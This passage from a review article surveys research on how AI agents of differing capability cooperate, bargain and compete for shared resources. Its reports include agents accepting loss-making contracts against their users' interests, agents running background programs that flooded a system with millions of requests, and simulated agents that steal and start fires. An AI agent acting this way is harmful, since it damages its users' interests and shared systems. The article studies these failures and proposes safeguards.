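Sun and colleagues' own data also suggest that the weak partner matters. GPT-5 did much better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro in uniform pairs, but the two were almost equally successful when paired with GPT-4.1-nano. Upgrading the strong partner made little difference while the weak one stayed the same. Sun and colleagues tested only three combinations, all with the same weak model, and say the result shows that the pattern exists, not how common it is.

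The two papers are therefore compatible. An operator who must combine a strong and a weak agent would do better to let the strong one produce or check the final answer than to have it only advise.

### Teams with three levels of capability

*Collective Emergent Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) extended this work to teams of three. Each question required several linked facts, which the researchers divided among the agents. The agents answered alone and then revised their answers twice after reading each other's reasoning. Two of the teams combined a weak, a medium and a strong model.

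The researchers tracked whether facts that one agent started with later appeared in another agent's reasoning. The table covers one of the two question sets and counts only facts that the receiving agent had not already stated.

| Agent that held the fact | Reached the weak agent | Reached the medium agent | Reached the strong agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | – | 29% | 27% |
| Medium | 54% | – | 37% |
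| Strong | 53% | 37% | – |

Facts held by the weak agent were the least likely to reach the others. It may have explained them badly, or the others may have paid less attention to it. The weak agent learned more from the others than they learned from each other.

On the second question set, agents received at least 97% of their missing facts in every direction of transfer. Wang, Li and colleagues still report an advantage for transfer from strong to weak, but they measured how many facts an agent gained overall, and the weak agents could gain more because they started with more facts missing.

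These results are tentative, and the researchers call them exploratory. The three levels come from a single score on one of the question sets. That score put GPT-5.6 Terra in the medium group and the lightweight Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the strong one. Some of the reused data also had mismatched context, which affected 69 of the 100 questions behind the table.

They do not give overall scores for the teams with all three levels, so nobody can calculate a composition effect for those teams. They do compare uniform teams with teams that mix two models of the same level. On the first question set, two copies of Mistral Small and one of Claude Haiku 4.5 gained more accuracy from communicating than three copies of either model. On the second set, the same mixed team gained 29 percentage points more than three copies of Mistral but 32 fewer than three copies of Haiku, so mixing looks either very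 helpful or very harmful depending on which uniform team it is compared with.

### From failed mazes to accidents

These experiments don't measure how severe accidents are, because failing a maze harms nobody. They also measure the accident rate poorly, because a pair that stops safely 3 steps from the goal gets the same score as a pair that walks into a wall from the same cell. To study accidents, researchers would need to count wall collisions per run separately from runs in which the agents got stuck.

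The maze is also safer than many real environments because both agents must approve each move, so neither can undo the other's work or act alone on a misunderstanding. On a shared server, an agent can often act without another's approval. If one agent writes 03/04 to mean 3 April and another reads it as 4 March, the second could delete the wrong backup before either notices. The maze experiment shows that capable models, even identical ones, can misunderstand each other in this way, but it doesn't measure how often such misunderstandings would cause damage.

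The tests with divided facts suggest another possible cause of accidents. If only a weak agent knows that a file is still in use, a stronger agent may delete the file because it never took the weak agent's warning into account. An operator could guard against this by having software check whether a file is in use before any agent deletes it, so that safety does not depend on the warning.

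## Strong and weak models bargaining with each other

A buyer and a seller who negotiate through AI agents both want a deal, but every extra dollar on the price helps the seller and hurts the buyer. A more capable agent can therefore harm the other side simply by doing its job well.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports a test of this with real goods. For a week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, each of whom had $100 to spend. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then advertised items on Slack, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

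### Four copies of one market

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same employees, goods and instructions. In two of the markets, every agent ran Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest, instead. Participants learned about this difference, and which market was real, only after a survey. The real market was one of the two that used only Opus. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

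If people chose their own models, those who chose a cheap one might also own cheaper things or ask less for them. Here Haiku was assigned at random, so a systematic difference between the two groups should come from the model.

An agent's average selling price depends mostly on what its user owns, since a snowboard costs more than a bag of ping-pong balls. Because Anthropic repeated the market with the same items, it could compare the prices that different models got for each one. For example, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

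The price comparison is less reliable than the random assignment because it includes only items that sold at least twice, and the agents chose whom to trade with. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

### What the stronger model gained

The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05.

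| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per user | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| User's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price effects for selling and buying are 13% and 12% of the mean price, $20.05. They are a fifth or more of the median price, $12, but the mean is a fairer comparison because the effects are also averages. Both estimates are imprecise, with *p*-values that imply 95% intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for selling and $0.50 to $4.40 for buying.

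In the real market, the average participant sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. At that rate, a Haiku user would end the week about $14 worse off than an Opus user, not counting the deals Haiku failed to make. Some of those deals probably went to Opus users, because only one agent can buy a given item. The experiment therefore doesn't show that giving everybody Opus would add two deals per person.

Sales by an Opus agent to a Haiku agent averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. This $5.55 difference overstates the weaker buyer's loss because the two averages cover different goods. For the same item, a Haiku buyer paid an estimated $2.45 more than an Opus buyer. That estimate assumes Haiku overpays by the same amount whichever model is selling, so its loss against Opus sellers could be larger.

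Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for that, the effect on selling prices was not significant. Buyers who gave the instruction did not pay less. Users with the weaker model had no obvious way to make up for the disadvantage.

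### A disadvantage that users did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of Opus's trades and 11 preferred the results of Haiku's.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, but this is less well supported than the disadvantage itself. With only 28 people, the 95% interval for the share who prefer their Opus results runs from about 42% to 76%, so a larger study might show that a clear majority noticed. The average fairness rating could also hide a difference. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku user's overpriced purchases and underpriced sales would cancel out.

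But the participants could notice this more easily than ordinary customers could, because the survey showed them their results from all four markets. Someone who sells a bike for $38 in a real market never learns that another agent would have sold it for $65.

Many companies find out about problems from complaints, which depend on three things:

complaints = harmful deals × share that users notice × share of those that users report

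If users notice almost none of the harmful deals, complaints about them stay near zero no matter how many occur. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 users on each model, and 1% of each group complain, mostly about late deliveries. The two groups look the same to the operator, although at the rate above the Haiku users are losing a total of $140,000 a week.

Complaints can also draw attention to the wrong failures. In the real market, an agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already owned. The user could easily see the mistake, but it came from missing information rather than a capability gap, since both sides of that market ran the stronger model. An operator who relied on complaints would hear about the snowboard but not the bike.

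Total sales would not reveal the problem either, because a bad price mostly moves money from one user to another. To find the loss, an operator has to record which model acted for each side and compare the prices they got. For standard goods, it can also use the going rate as a benchmark. For second-hand goods, it could randomly give some users a different model, as Anthropic did.

### Contracts that lose money

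The owner of a second-hand bike may be happy to sell it even at a poor price. In business, an agent can also sign a contract that is worse than no contract. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measured how often this happens in simulated deals between a manufacturer and a shop.

The seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60. They bargain over a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*, taking turns to make offers for up to ten rounds. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Actual demand *D* varies around the average with a standard deviation of 10, so the expected profits are

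seller's profit = *T* − 30*q*

buyer's profit = 60 × (average of the smaller of *D* and *q*) − *T*

Liang and Xu tested nine models from three companies, at three levels of capability. Each agent had the formula for its own profit and was told not to accept a loss. The table shows the percentage of agreements in which at least one side lost money when two copies of the same model bargained.

| Level | OpenAI | Google | Alibaba | All three |
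|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2: 0 | Gemini-3-Pro: 0 | Qwen3-Max: 0 | 0.0 |
| Middle | GPT-5-mini: 0 | Gemini-3-Flash: 0 | Qwen3-32B: 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini: 36.2 | Gemini-2.5-Flash: 2.9 | Qwen2.5-14B: 20.0 | 19.2 |

The whole study covers 9,840 negotiations, but these rates come from the 2,136 agreements that copies of the same model reached with each other. The rate of zero for flagship models is based on 720 negotiations, so their true rate could be as high as about 0.4%. At that rate, a company that signs 100,000 contracts a year would sign about 400 bad ones.

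In one typical failure, a buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units and said this would leave a small profit. The buyer's shop would take in $2,400 only if it sold all 40. Because demand sometimes falls short of 40 and the shop can't sell more than it has, it sells 36 units on average and takes in $2,161, so the buyer had agreed to a deal that loses $239 on average. In another case, a seller whose costs were $1,350 offered 45 units for $900 and said this would cover its costs.

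Buyers accepted losses in 5.1% of agreements, compared with 1.4% for sellers. The buyer's calculation is harder, since a seller only has to multiply a quantity by a cost.

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two of the nine models that do not reason at length before they answer, account for nearly all of the losses. They are also among the oldest, so the study cannot establish that the lack of reasoning causes the losses. Giving GPT-5.2 a larger reasoning budget made it settle faster but did not significantly change the total value of its deals.

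These loss-making contracts hardly affect the two sides' combined profit, because most of what one side loses goes to the other. According to Liang and Xu, they account for only 12% of the value that agents failed to create, while poor terms in contracts that were profitable for both sides account for 63%. Someone who evaluated the models only by total value would therefore miss most of the harm from an error that GPT-4o-mini made in more than a third of its agreements.

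### The gap effect and the floor effect

The *gap effect* is how much worse a weak agent does against a stronger opponent than against an equal one. The *floor effect* is the harm that comes from the weak agent's own errors, even against an equal. The loss-making contracts in the table are a floor effect, since both sides ran the same model.

Liang and Xu measured the gap effect by pairing GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini, a less capable model from the same company.

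| Seller | Buyer | Seller's average profit | Buyer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $777 | $655 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 |

GPT-5-mini earned $93 less as a buyer and $97 less as a seller when it faced GPT-5.2 instead of a copy of itself, a drop of 12% to 14%. It never accepted a loss-making contract from its own copy. GPT-5.2 gained $217 as a buyer from facing the weaker model, but only $5 as a seller.

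The mixed pairs averaged about $1,499 in combined profit, compared with $1,483 for the average of the two uniform pairs. Mixing the models therefore had almost no effect on total profit, but it substantially changed how the profit was divided. An operator who owned both agents would have little reason to object to the mixture, but a customer who relied on GPT-5-mini would have reason to.

Project Deal's price effects also seem to come from the capability gap between the agents. By Anthropic's estimates, replacing Opus with Haiku lowers the price by $2.68 when the agent is selling and raises it by $2.45 when the agent is buying. Two weak agents would therefore settle on a price within 23 cents of what two strong ones would. But Anthropic did not run a market with only Haiku agents, which would have tested this directly and shown how many deals weak agents make with each other.

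An earlier study, *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), found both kinds of harm when nine models bargained over the prices of electronics, vehicles and houses. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model. Some buyers exceeded their users' budgets or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers went below wholesale cost. One test set the budget at 80% of the wholesale cost, so no deal could respect both users' limits and the right choice was to walk away.

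The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With a GPT-3.5 seller, the average discount differed by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and the worst buyer, while with a GPT-3.5 buyer it differed by 14.9 points between sellers. But in Project Deal, a better model was worth about the same to a buyer as to a seller, so whether a capability gap does more damage on the buying or the selling side may depend on the market.

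It is unclear how the two effects combine. Liang and Xu's main tests did not pair any baseline model with a stronger one. A strong seller might push the price up until a careless buyer signs at a loss, which would make loss-making contracts even more common than they are between two careless agents. Or it might propose more sensible quantities and leave the buyer fewer chances to miscalculate.

### When the more capable model did not win

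The effect of a capability gap is less reliable between models from different companies. When Liang and Xu also paired the three flagship models with each other, Gemini-3-Pro took 67% of the profit as a buyer and kept 48% as a seller, while Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. Against the same GPT-5.2 buyer, Qwen3-Max kept 34% and the mid-level GPT-5-mini kept 48%. Yet Qwen3-Max was better than GPT-5-mini at finding valuable contracts. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, Qwen3-Max reached 99% of the possible total profit and GPT-5-mini reached 94%.

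Qwen3-Max seems to have lacked firmness rather than understanding. As a seller, it tended to answer offers with a price slightly above its costs, whereas Gemini-3-Pro opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the profit. This difference is closer to one of disposition than capability, and a general benchmark would probably not detect it.

Instructions can affect the outcome more than which model takes which side. Liang and Xu told the agents how quickly each side's profit would shrink with every extra round of bargaining. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained with each other, swapping which model was the buyer changed the buyer's share by 17 percentage points. Making the buyer patient and the seller impatient, instead of the reverse, changed it by about 40 points.

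Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, conclude that better models do not bargain better. They had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house with copies of themselves. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept no less than $225,000. People in the same situation settled at a median of $230,000. GPT-4.1-mini settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the full $10,000 between the two limits. GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller model, came closest to the human figure at $228,500.

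This is weak evidence against a gap effect. The same model played both sides, so a price of $225,000 would make it both a very good buyer and a very bad seller. Only pairing the models with each other would show which is stronger.

Shah and colleagues also varied how much each side needed the deal by giving one or the other a better alternative and more time. This should have moved the price in that side's favour. But when GPT-4o-mini also had details about the house, it settled at a median of $225,000 in all six versions, so it did not use its advantages to get a better price.

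An information advantage can also end up helping the other side. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a Qwen model negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the warranty and the delivery date. In some trials, only the seller received a ranked list of what the buyer cared about. The seller identified the buyer's priorities correctly, but then mostly gave the buyer what it wanted without asking for enough in return. The buyer's results improved and the seller's got worse. Both sides were equally capable, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a capability gap.

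General capability is therefore only a rough guide to which agent will do better in a negotiation. The clearest effects of a capability gap, in Project Deal and between the two GPT models, come from pairs made by the same company. Models in such pairs are trained more similarly, and their dispositions may differ less.

### Equal models, a minimum capability or a check on every contract

A marketplace could give both sides the same model. This removes the capability gap but leaves the floor effect, since 36% of the agreements between two copies of GPT-4o-mini were still loss-making. It doesn't guarantee an even split either. When Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer took 91% of the profit. A bias toward buyers evens out if users buy about as often as they sell, as in a market for second-hand goods, but a shop that only buys from manufacturers would benefit every time.

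It is also hard to require both sides to use equally capable models when each brings its own agent. A company that pays for a better model does so partly to negotiate better terms.

A minimum capability is easier to enforce than a rule about capability gaps because it applies to one agent at a time. A rule about gaps has to consider every pair, and nine models form 36 pairs. The minimum addresses the floor effect directly and also rules out the largest gaps by excluding the weakest agents, but smaller gaps remain. GPT-5-mini would pass any reasonable test for avoiding loss-making contracts, but it still earned 12% to 14% less against GPT-5.2.

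It is hard to decide where to set the minimum. A rule based on Liang and Xu's levels would ban both Gemini-2.5-Flash (a rate of 2.9%) and GPT-4o-mini (36.2%). A test on the task would separate them, but it could still miss some errors if each model faces only its own copy. Qwen3-Max made no loss-making contracts against its own copy, but as a seller to the other two flagships it was involved in 3 out of 480. Three cases could be due to chance, but they are a reason to include other companies' models in the test.

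*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) appears to further support a minimum level of capability. In simulated healthcare and finance tasks, a model with 8 billion parameters failed in 52% of turns even with careful instructions and safeguards, while two more capable models failed in less than 1%. With poor instructions, the more capable models failed in about half of turns.

However, these turns were designed to make agents fail, and another language model judged the results. The careful set-up differed from the poor one in several ways at once, and Bousetouane is affiliated with the company that develops the test. The paper warns against reading the figures as failure rates in real use, and none of the tasks involved bargaining. At most, the results suggest that good instructions cannot make up for a model that is too weak, and that a capable model still needs them.

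An automatic check is better than either rule at preventing loss-making contracts. Ordinary software can calculate both sides' profits from the formulas above and refuse any contract in which either is negative. The agents can then try again, so they may still reach a deal. The check works for any models, including a strong one that makes a rare mistake. Liang and Xu recommend such a check for both sides wherever baseline models negotiate.

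The check needs a number to compare the contract with. A shop can estimate its demand, though a wrong estimate would let bad contracts through. For a second-hand bike, the only available number may be the lowest price the seller named in advance. If that price was $30, a sale at $38 passes, even though a better agent would have earned $27 more. Preventing that loss requires a more capable agent for the seller, or a reference price the seller can see before agreeing.

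A marketplace that checks contracts for both sides has to know the most each buyer would pay and the least each seller would accept. Anyone who obtained those figures could take nearly all the gain from every deal. It would be safer for each side to run its own check and reveal only whether the contract passed.

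## Small language models competing for a scarce resource

Agents can interfere with each other without exchanging messages if too many of them try to use the same thing at once, such as a charging point or a network link. In March 2026, the physicist Neil Johnson published an experiment on this problem in which seven agents competed for a resource that could serve only some of them at a time. The agents ran on language models with 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough for a phone or a car and much weaker than most of the models that solved mazes or bargained.

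In each round, every agent decides whether to try to use the resource, which has room for *C* agents. If more than *C* try, they overload it. Mori and Johnson (2026) give the payoffs for a companion experiment on the same problem in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*. An agent gains a point if it tries and there is room, or if it holds back and the others cause an overload. Otherwise it loses a point. With seven agents and a capacity of 2, if three try, they each lose a point and the other four each gain one. If only two try, they each gain a point and the other five each lose one, so an agent can't do well by always holding back.

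The game is a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur described in 1994. People enjoy the bar only when it isn't crowded. No method of predicting attendance can work for everyone, because if everyone expects an empty bar, they all go and it fills up.

### Five kinds of population

Johnson's simplest population had identical agents that did not learn. In a second, identical agents learned from their own results. Two more populations used a variety of models, and the agents learned in only one of them. In the fifth, agents with different models learned and also formed what Johnson calls tribes, groups whose members acted alike.

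When the resource's capacity was below about half the population, identical agents that did not learn overloaded it least. Using different models and letting agents learn each increased overload. Group formation reduced it again, but not to the level of the identical agents that did not learn. When capacity was above about half the population, diverse agents that learned did best and almost never overloaded the resource, and group formation made results slightly worse.

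Johnson concludes that a single number, the ratio of capacity to population, determines whether more sophisticated agents help or harm. An operator can know this ratio before deploying any agents.

### Average demand and its variance

The overload rate depends on how many agents try on average, and on how much that number varies from round to round. If each agent tries with probability *p*, and agents act in groups that each decide as one, then

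variance of demand = *p*(1 − *p*) × sum of the squared group sizes

The sum of squared group sizes is 7 for seven agents that decide separately, 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 for groups of 3, 3 and 1, and 49 for one bloc of seven. Mori and Johnson express the same relationship using the correlation *ρ* between pairs of agents, with a variance of *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] for *N* agents. In groups of 3, 3 and 1, 6 of the 21 pairs always agree, so *ρ* averages 0.286 and *N*[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*] is 7 × (1 + 6 × 0.286), which is again 19.

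For a capacity of 2, the natural choice of *p* is 2/7, which makes average demand equal to capacity. If seven agents act independently, there is a 9.5% chance that none of them tries to use the resource, a 26.6% chance that one does and a 31.9% chance that two do. In the remaining 32% of rounds, more than two try, which overloads the resource. The table compares these results with those for the two grouped populations at the same *p*.

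| How the seven agents decide | Sum of squared group sizes | Overload rate per round | Average number over capacity in an overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 7 | 32% | 1.4 |
| In groups of 3, 3 and 1 | 19 | 49% | 1.8 |
| As one bloc | 49 | 29% | 5.0 |

Mori and Johnson argue that correlated choices raise the overload rate by increasing the variance. That is true for the groups of three, but the bloc has the largest variance and the lowest overload rate. Its rate is low because the whole bloc stays away in 71% of rounds, but its overloads are much more severe. On an electricity grid, exceeding capacity by five agents could cause a blackout, while exceeding it by one would only dim the lights.

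The figure of 19 also assumes that the two groups of three decide independently. *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, Johnson and Hui's earlier analysis of similar games, describes how a crowd and an "anticrowd" that always does the opposite partly cancel out, so that only the difference in their sizes adds to the variance. Two opposed groups of three cancel completely, which reduces the sum from 19 to 1. Three agents then try in every round, and the seventh joins them in some, so demand is always 3 or 4, which is above a capacity of 2 but within a capacity of 4. Johnson similarly explains the crossover as the point where opposing groups first fit within the capacity.

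### The advantage of knowing the right probability

Johnson built the identical agents with the right access probability, *C*/7, so their average demand matched capacity from the start. The other agents lacked this probability. Its effect can be judged by comparing the baseline with seven agents that each toss a fair coin regardless of capacity, and with the two opposed groups of three plus a seventh agent that tosses a coin.

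| Capacity | Overload rate, each tries with probability *C*/7 | Overload rate, each tosses a fair coin | Overload rate, opposed groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 77% | 100% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% | 0% |

The coins are identical and do not learn, yet they reproduce the reversal at half the population because their average demand stays at 3.5 while the baseline's follows capacity. Johnson's crossover may therefore come mainly from where average demand settled, and would then be weak evidence about whether diversity or learning is dangerous.

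The overload rate also doesn't measure unused capacity. It would be zero if no agent ever tried to use the resource. At a capacity of 5, the coin-tossing agents leave an average of 1.6 places empty, compared with 0.5 for the baseline.

Diversity can even reduce overload if average demand stays the same. For a given average, the variance of demand is largest when all independent agents have the same probability of trying. At the other extreme, two agents always try and five never do, so a capacity of 2 is exactly enough in every round, but the five never get the resource. Johnson also found that some agents did very well in populations that often overloaded the resource, so the population's overload rate does not show which agents do badly.

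Model diversity is also not the same as a capability gap, since Johnson's models may all have been about equally good at the game. All of them were tiny by current standards. A test of capability differences would need to measure how well each agent plays and give every group the same information about capacity.

### Groups of larger models

Mori and Johnson ran the companion experiment with commercial models, in groups of three or four. They told each agent the number of players, the capacity and the recent attendance, and gave it a personality such as "optimist" or "risk-averse". The large models were GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the small ones were GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku.

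With four agents and a capacity of 2, groups of large models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and groups of small models in 53.8%. Agents that each tried to use the resource with probability 1/2 would overload it in 31.25% of rounds. Mori and Johnson give no margins of error. They conclude that more capable agents can be less safe together, but they acknowledge that the 43 runs also varied personality and the method of adding randomness, so model size may not explain the difference.

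The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If 72.5% of rounds were overloads, at least three of the four agents tried in each of those rounds, so the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson grouped the agents by behaviour, and one cluster of 42 agents included 19 of the 20 from their four-agent runs with large models. Agents in that cluster took part in an overload in an average of 21% of rounds. Even if the other 23 had never taken part in one, the cluster's average would be above 23%. The two figures may come from different sets of runs.

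The payoffs themselves encourage overload. Mori and Johnson told the agents to maximise their own points, and the baseline of 31.25% assumes they try to match capacity. Suppose all four try with the same probability *p*, and none can gain by changing its own. An agent wins by trying if at most one of the other three tries, and wins by holding back if all three do. These chances are equal when

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*³

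which gives *p* = 0.65 and an overload rate of 57%. The small models were therefore about as safe as independent agents that play this game selfishly and well. The large models did worse than that, if the 72.5% is right.

Personality affected overload more than model size did. In groups of three large-model agents with a capacity of 1, overload was 25% when all were risk-averse, 81% when all followed trends, and 89% when all were optimists. That is a range of 64 percentage points, compared with a difference of 19 points between large and small models.

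Mori and Johnson suggest that the agents overloaded the resource because they reasoned alike and acted together. Their own measurements give little support for this in the groups with a shared personality, where the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. The optimists tried to use the resource too often. Three agents that each try 80% of the time exceed a capacity of one in about 90% of rounds, even if they choose independently.

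Mori and Johnson grouped about a quarter of all the agents into a cautious, or "conservative", cluster. These agents went an average of 73.5 rounds in a row without getting the resource, and three never got it in 100 rounds. An alarm that responds only to overloads would miss an agent that has in effect stopped working.

### Copies that make the same choice

In Anthropic's experiments, identical agents collided far more than Johnson's results would suggest. When 30 copies of one model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop", so about a third of all possible pairs (153 of 435) chose the same name. In another test, Anthropic asked agents to each make something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar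 projects still ran into similar failures.

Anthropic also had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

Anthropic attributes the flood of requests to agents behaving alike, but it does not report a comparison with a group running different models. Agents in such a group would also have a reason to ask more often than their rivals. The number of rejected requests is a poor measure of severity because one waiting job can generate thousands of them, and Anthropic does not say how many jobs never got through. A cap on requests per agent would limit the flood whichever models the agents ran.

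The branch names are clearer evidence that the agents were alike, because the agents had nothing to gain from choosing the same name. According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their model, the software around it and the information in front of it, so agents that match in all three tend to make the same choice. Johnson's simplest agents, by contrast, were identical in their probability of trying, but each made its own random draw, so in any one round some tried and others did not.

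Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to differ from one another more than the agents in its tests, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude.

### When copies spread out and when they crowd

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested what makes copies of a model choose differently. Nine copies each had one job and one round left to send it to a server. The larger server could process six jobs and the smaller one two. An out-of-date report listed the larger server as down, but all nine agents also saw a record of a job that had just succeeded there.

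The nine agents finish eight jobs if seven choose the larger server and two choose the smaller, but only six if all nine choose the larger. If they choose independently, they can average at most 7.4 jobs, which happens when each picks the larger server with a probability of about 0.74.

With four of the five models, nearly every agent chose the larger server, and the groups finished about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent most of its requests to the smaller server and finished 4.9 jobs. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned at greater length than GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 but crowded the larger server just as much. In a separate test, telling Luna and Haiku that nine agents were competing did not prevent the crowding.

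Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each agent's instructions, without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents had the same number, and in others each had a different one.

| Average jobs finished, out of a possible 8 | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
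| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The experiment used the same set of numbers in both kinds of group. Sol chose the larger server 160 times out of 216 when groups shared a number and 158 times when they did not, so average demand was almost the same. Only the correlation between agents changed, and it made a difference of about two jobs in eight. This is much stronger evidence that correlation causes harm than Mori and Johnson's overload rates, where average demand also changed.

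Haiku agents ignored their numbers and spread across the two servers only when an explicit rule sent those with a number below 0.22 to the smaller server. When the rule also sent everyone else to the larger one, Haiku and Sol both followed it exactly and averaged 7.46 jobs. A scheduler that assigned seven agents to one server and two to the other would finish all eight jobs every time.

Copies of a model can also spread out when the evidence is ambiguous. In one test, Luna's agents chose the larger server 52% of the time without the record of the successful job, and they finished 6.29 jobs. With the record, nearly all of them chose that server, and they finished 6.04 jobs. The difference could be due to chance, but the group did not finish more jobs with the record, even though it was correct and helped every agent find the working server.

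Crowding is harmful only if the crowd doesn't fit. If *n* agents have *h* rounds left, and all choose a server with capacity *a* while another with capacity *b* stands idle, then

jobs lost = min(*n*, *h*(*a* + *b*)) − min(*n*, *ha*)

For nine agents and one round, the loss is 8 − 6 = 2. For six agents it is 6 − 6 = 0, and nine agents with two rounds also lose nothing. Haiku's agents always chose the larger server in these cases, and their losses matched the formula exactly. The ratio of capacity to population therefore matters here too, as does the time available for another attempt.

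### One warning on two roads

A single sentence can make copies of a model crowd together when they would otherwise spread out. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly chose between two identical roads. Travel time on a road was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers using it, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. When the agents received a daily tip on which road had been less crowded the day before, they stayed close to an even split and averaged 64 minutes.

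The researchers then added a warning that many drivers would see the same tip and switch. Each agent reasoned about what the others would do, and about 96% reached the same conclusion and avoided the recommended road. The average travel time rose to 95 minutes. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent that left the crowded road alone would have saved 69 minutes, but the agents stayed on it for 100 rounds.

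Giving the warning to a minority of agents worked better than giving it to all of them. In groups of 20, the average travel time was 71 minutes when all the agents received only the previous day's travel times, 65 when five received the tip and warning instead, and 95 when all 20 did. The five who avoided the quieter road offset the others' tendency to rush to it.

Ezaki and colleagues also mixed agents with people, all of whom saw the tip and the warning.

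| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average time (minutes) | Agents' average time | Everyone's average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

The midpoint between the average journey times of the all-human and all-agent groups is 79 minutes, so the evenly mixed groups had a composition effect of −17 minutes. This comparison is rough because the groups played at different times and only the people earned money for short journeys. Some of the reduction didn't require anyone to change their behaviour. If people and agents had chosen roads as they did in unmixed groups, their choices would have partly balanced each other, and the average would have been about 68 minutes. People lowered the average further by favouring the road that the agents avoided. They took it 83% of the time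 in the evenly mixed groups, compared with 51% in all-human ones.

The agents' users would not have shared equally in the benefit. With 15 agents, the group did far better than an all-agent group, but people's journeys took little more than half as long as the agents'. To get these shorter journeys, people only had to be willing to try the emptier road and stay on it, and did not need to be more skilled at the game.

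Ezaki and colleagues did not test groups that mixed different AI models, but their separate tests of each model suggest that mixing them would have helped less than adding people did. Under the warning, GPT-5.4 mini took the recommended road 4% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each took it 13% of the time. If these rates stayed the same in an equal mixture of the three, 90% of drivers would still take the same road, and the average journey would last about 86 minutes.

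## A simulated town with one model or several

Emergence World, a simulation built by the company Emergence AI, gave agents far more freedom than the driving game, where each agent made one choice per round. For 15 days, the agents in Emergence World could write blogs, pass laws, steal from each other and set buildings on fire.

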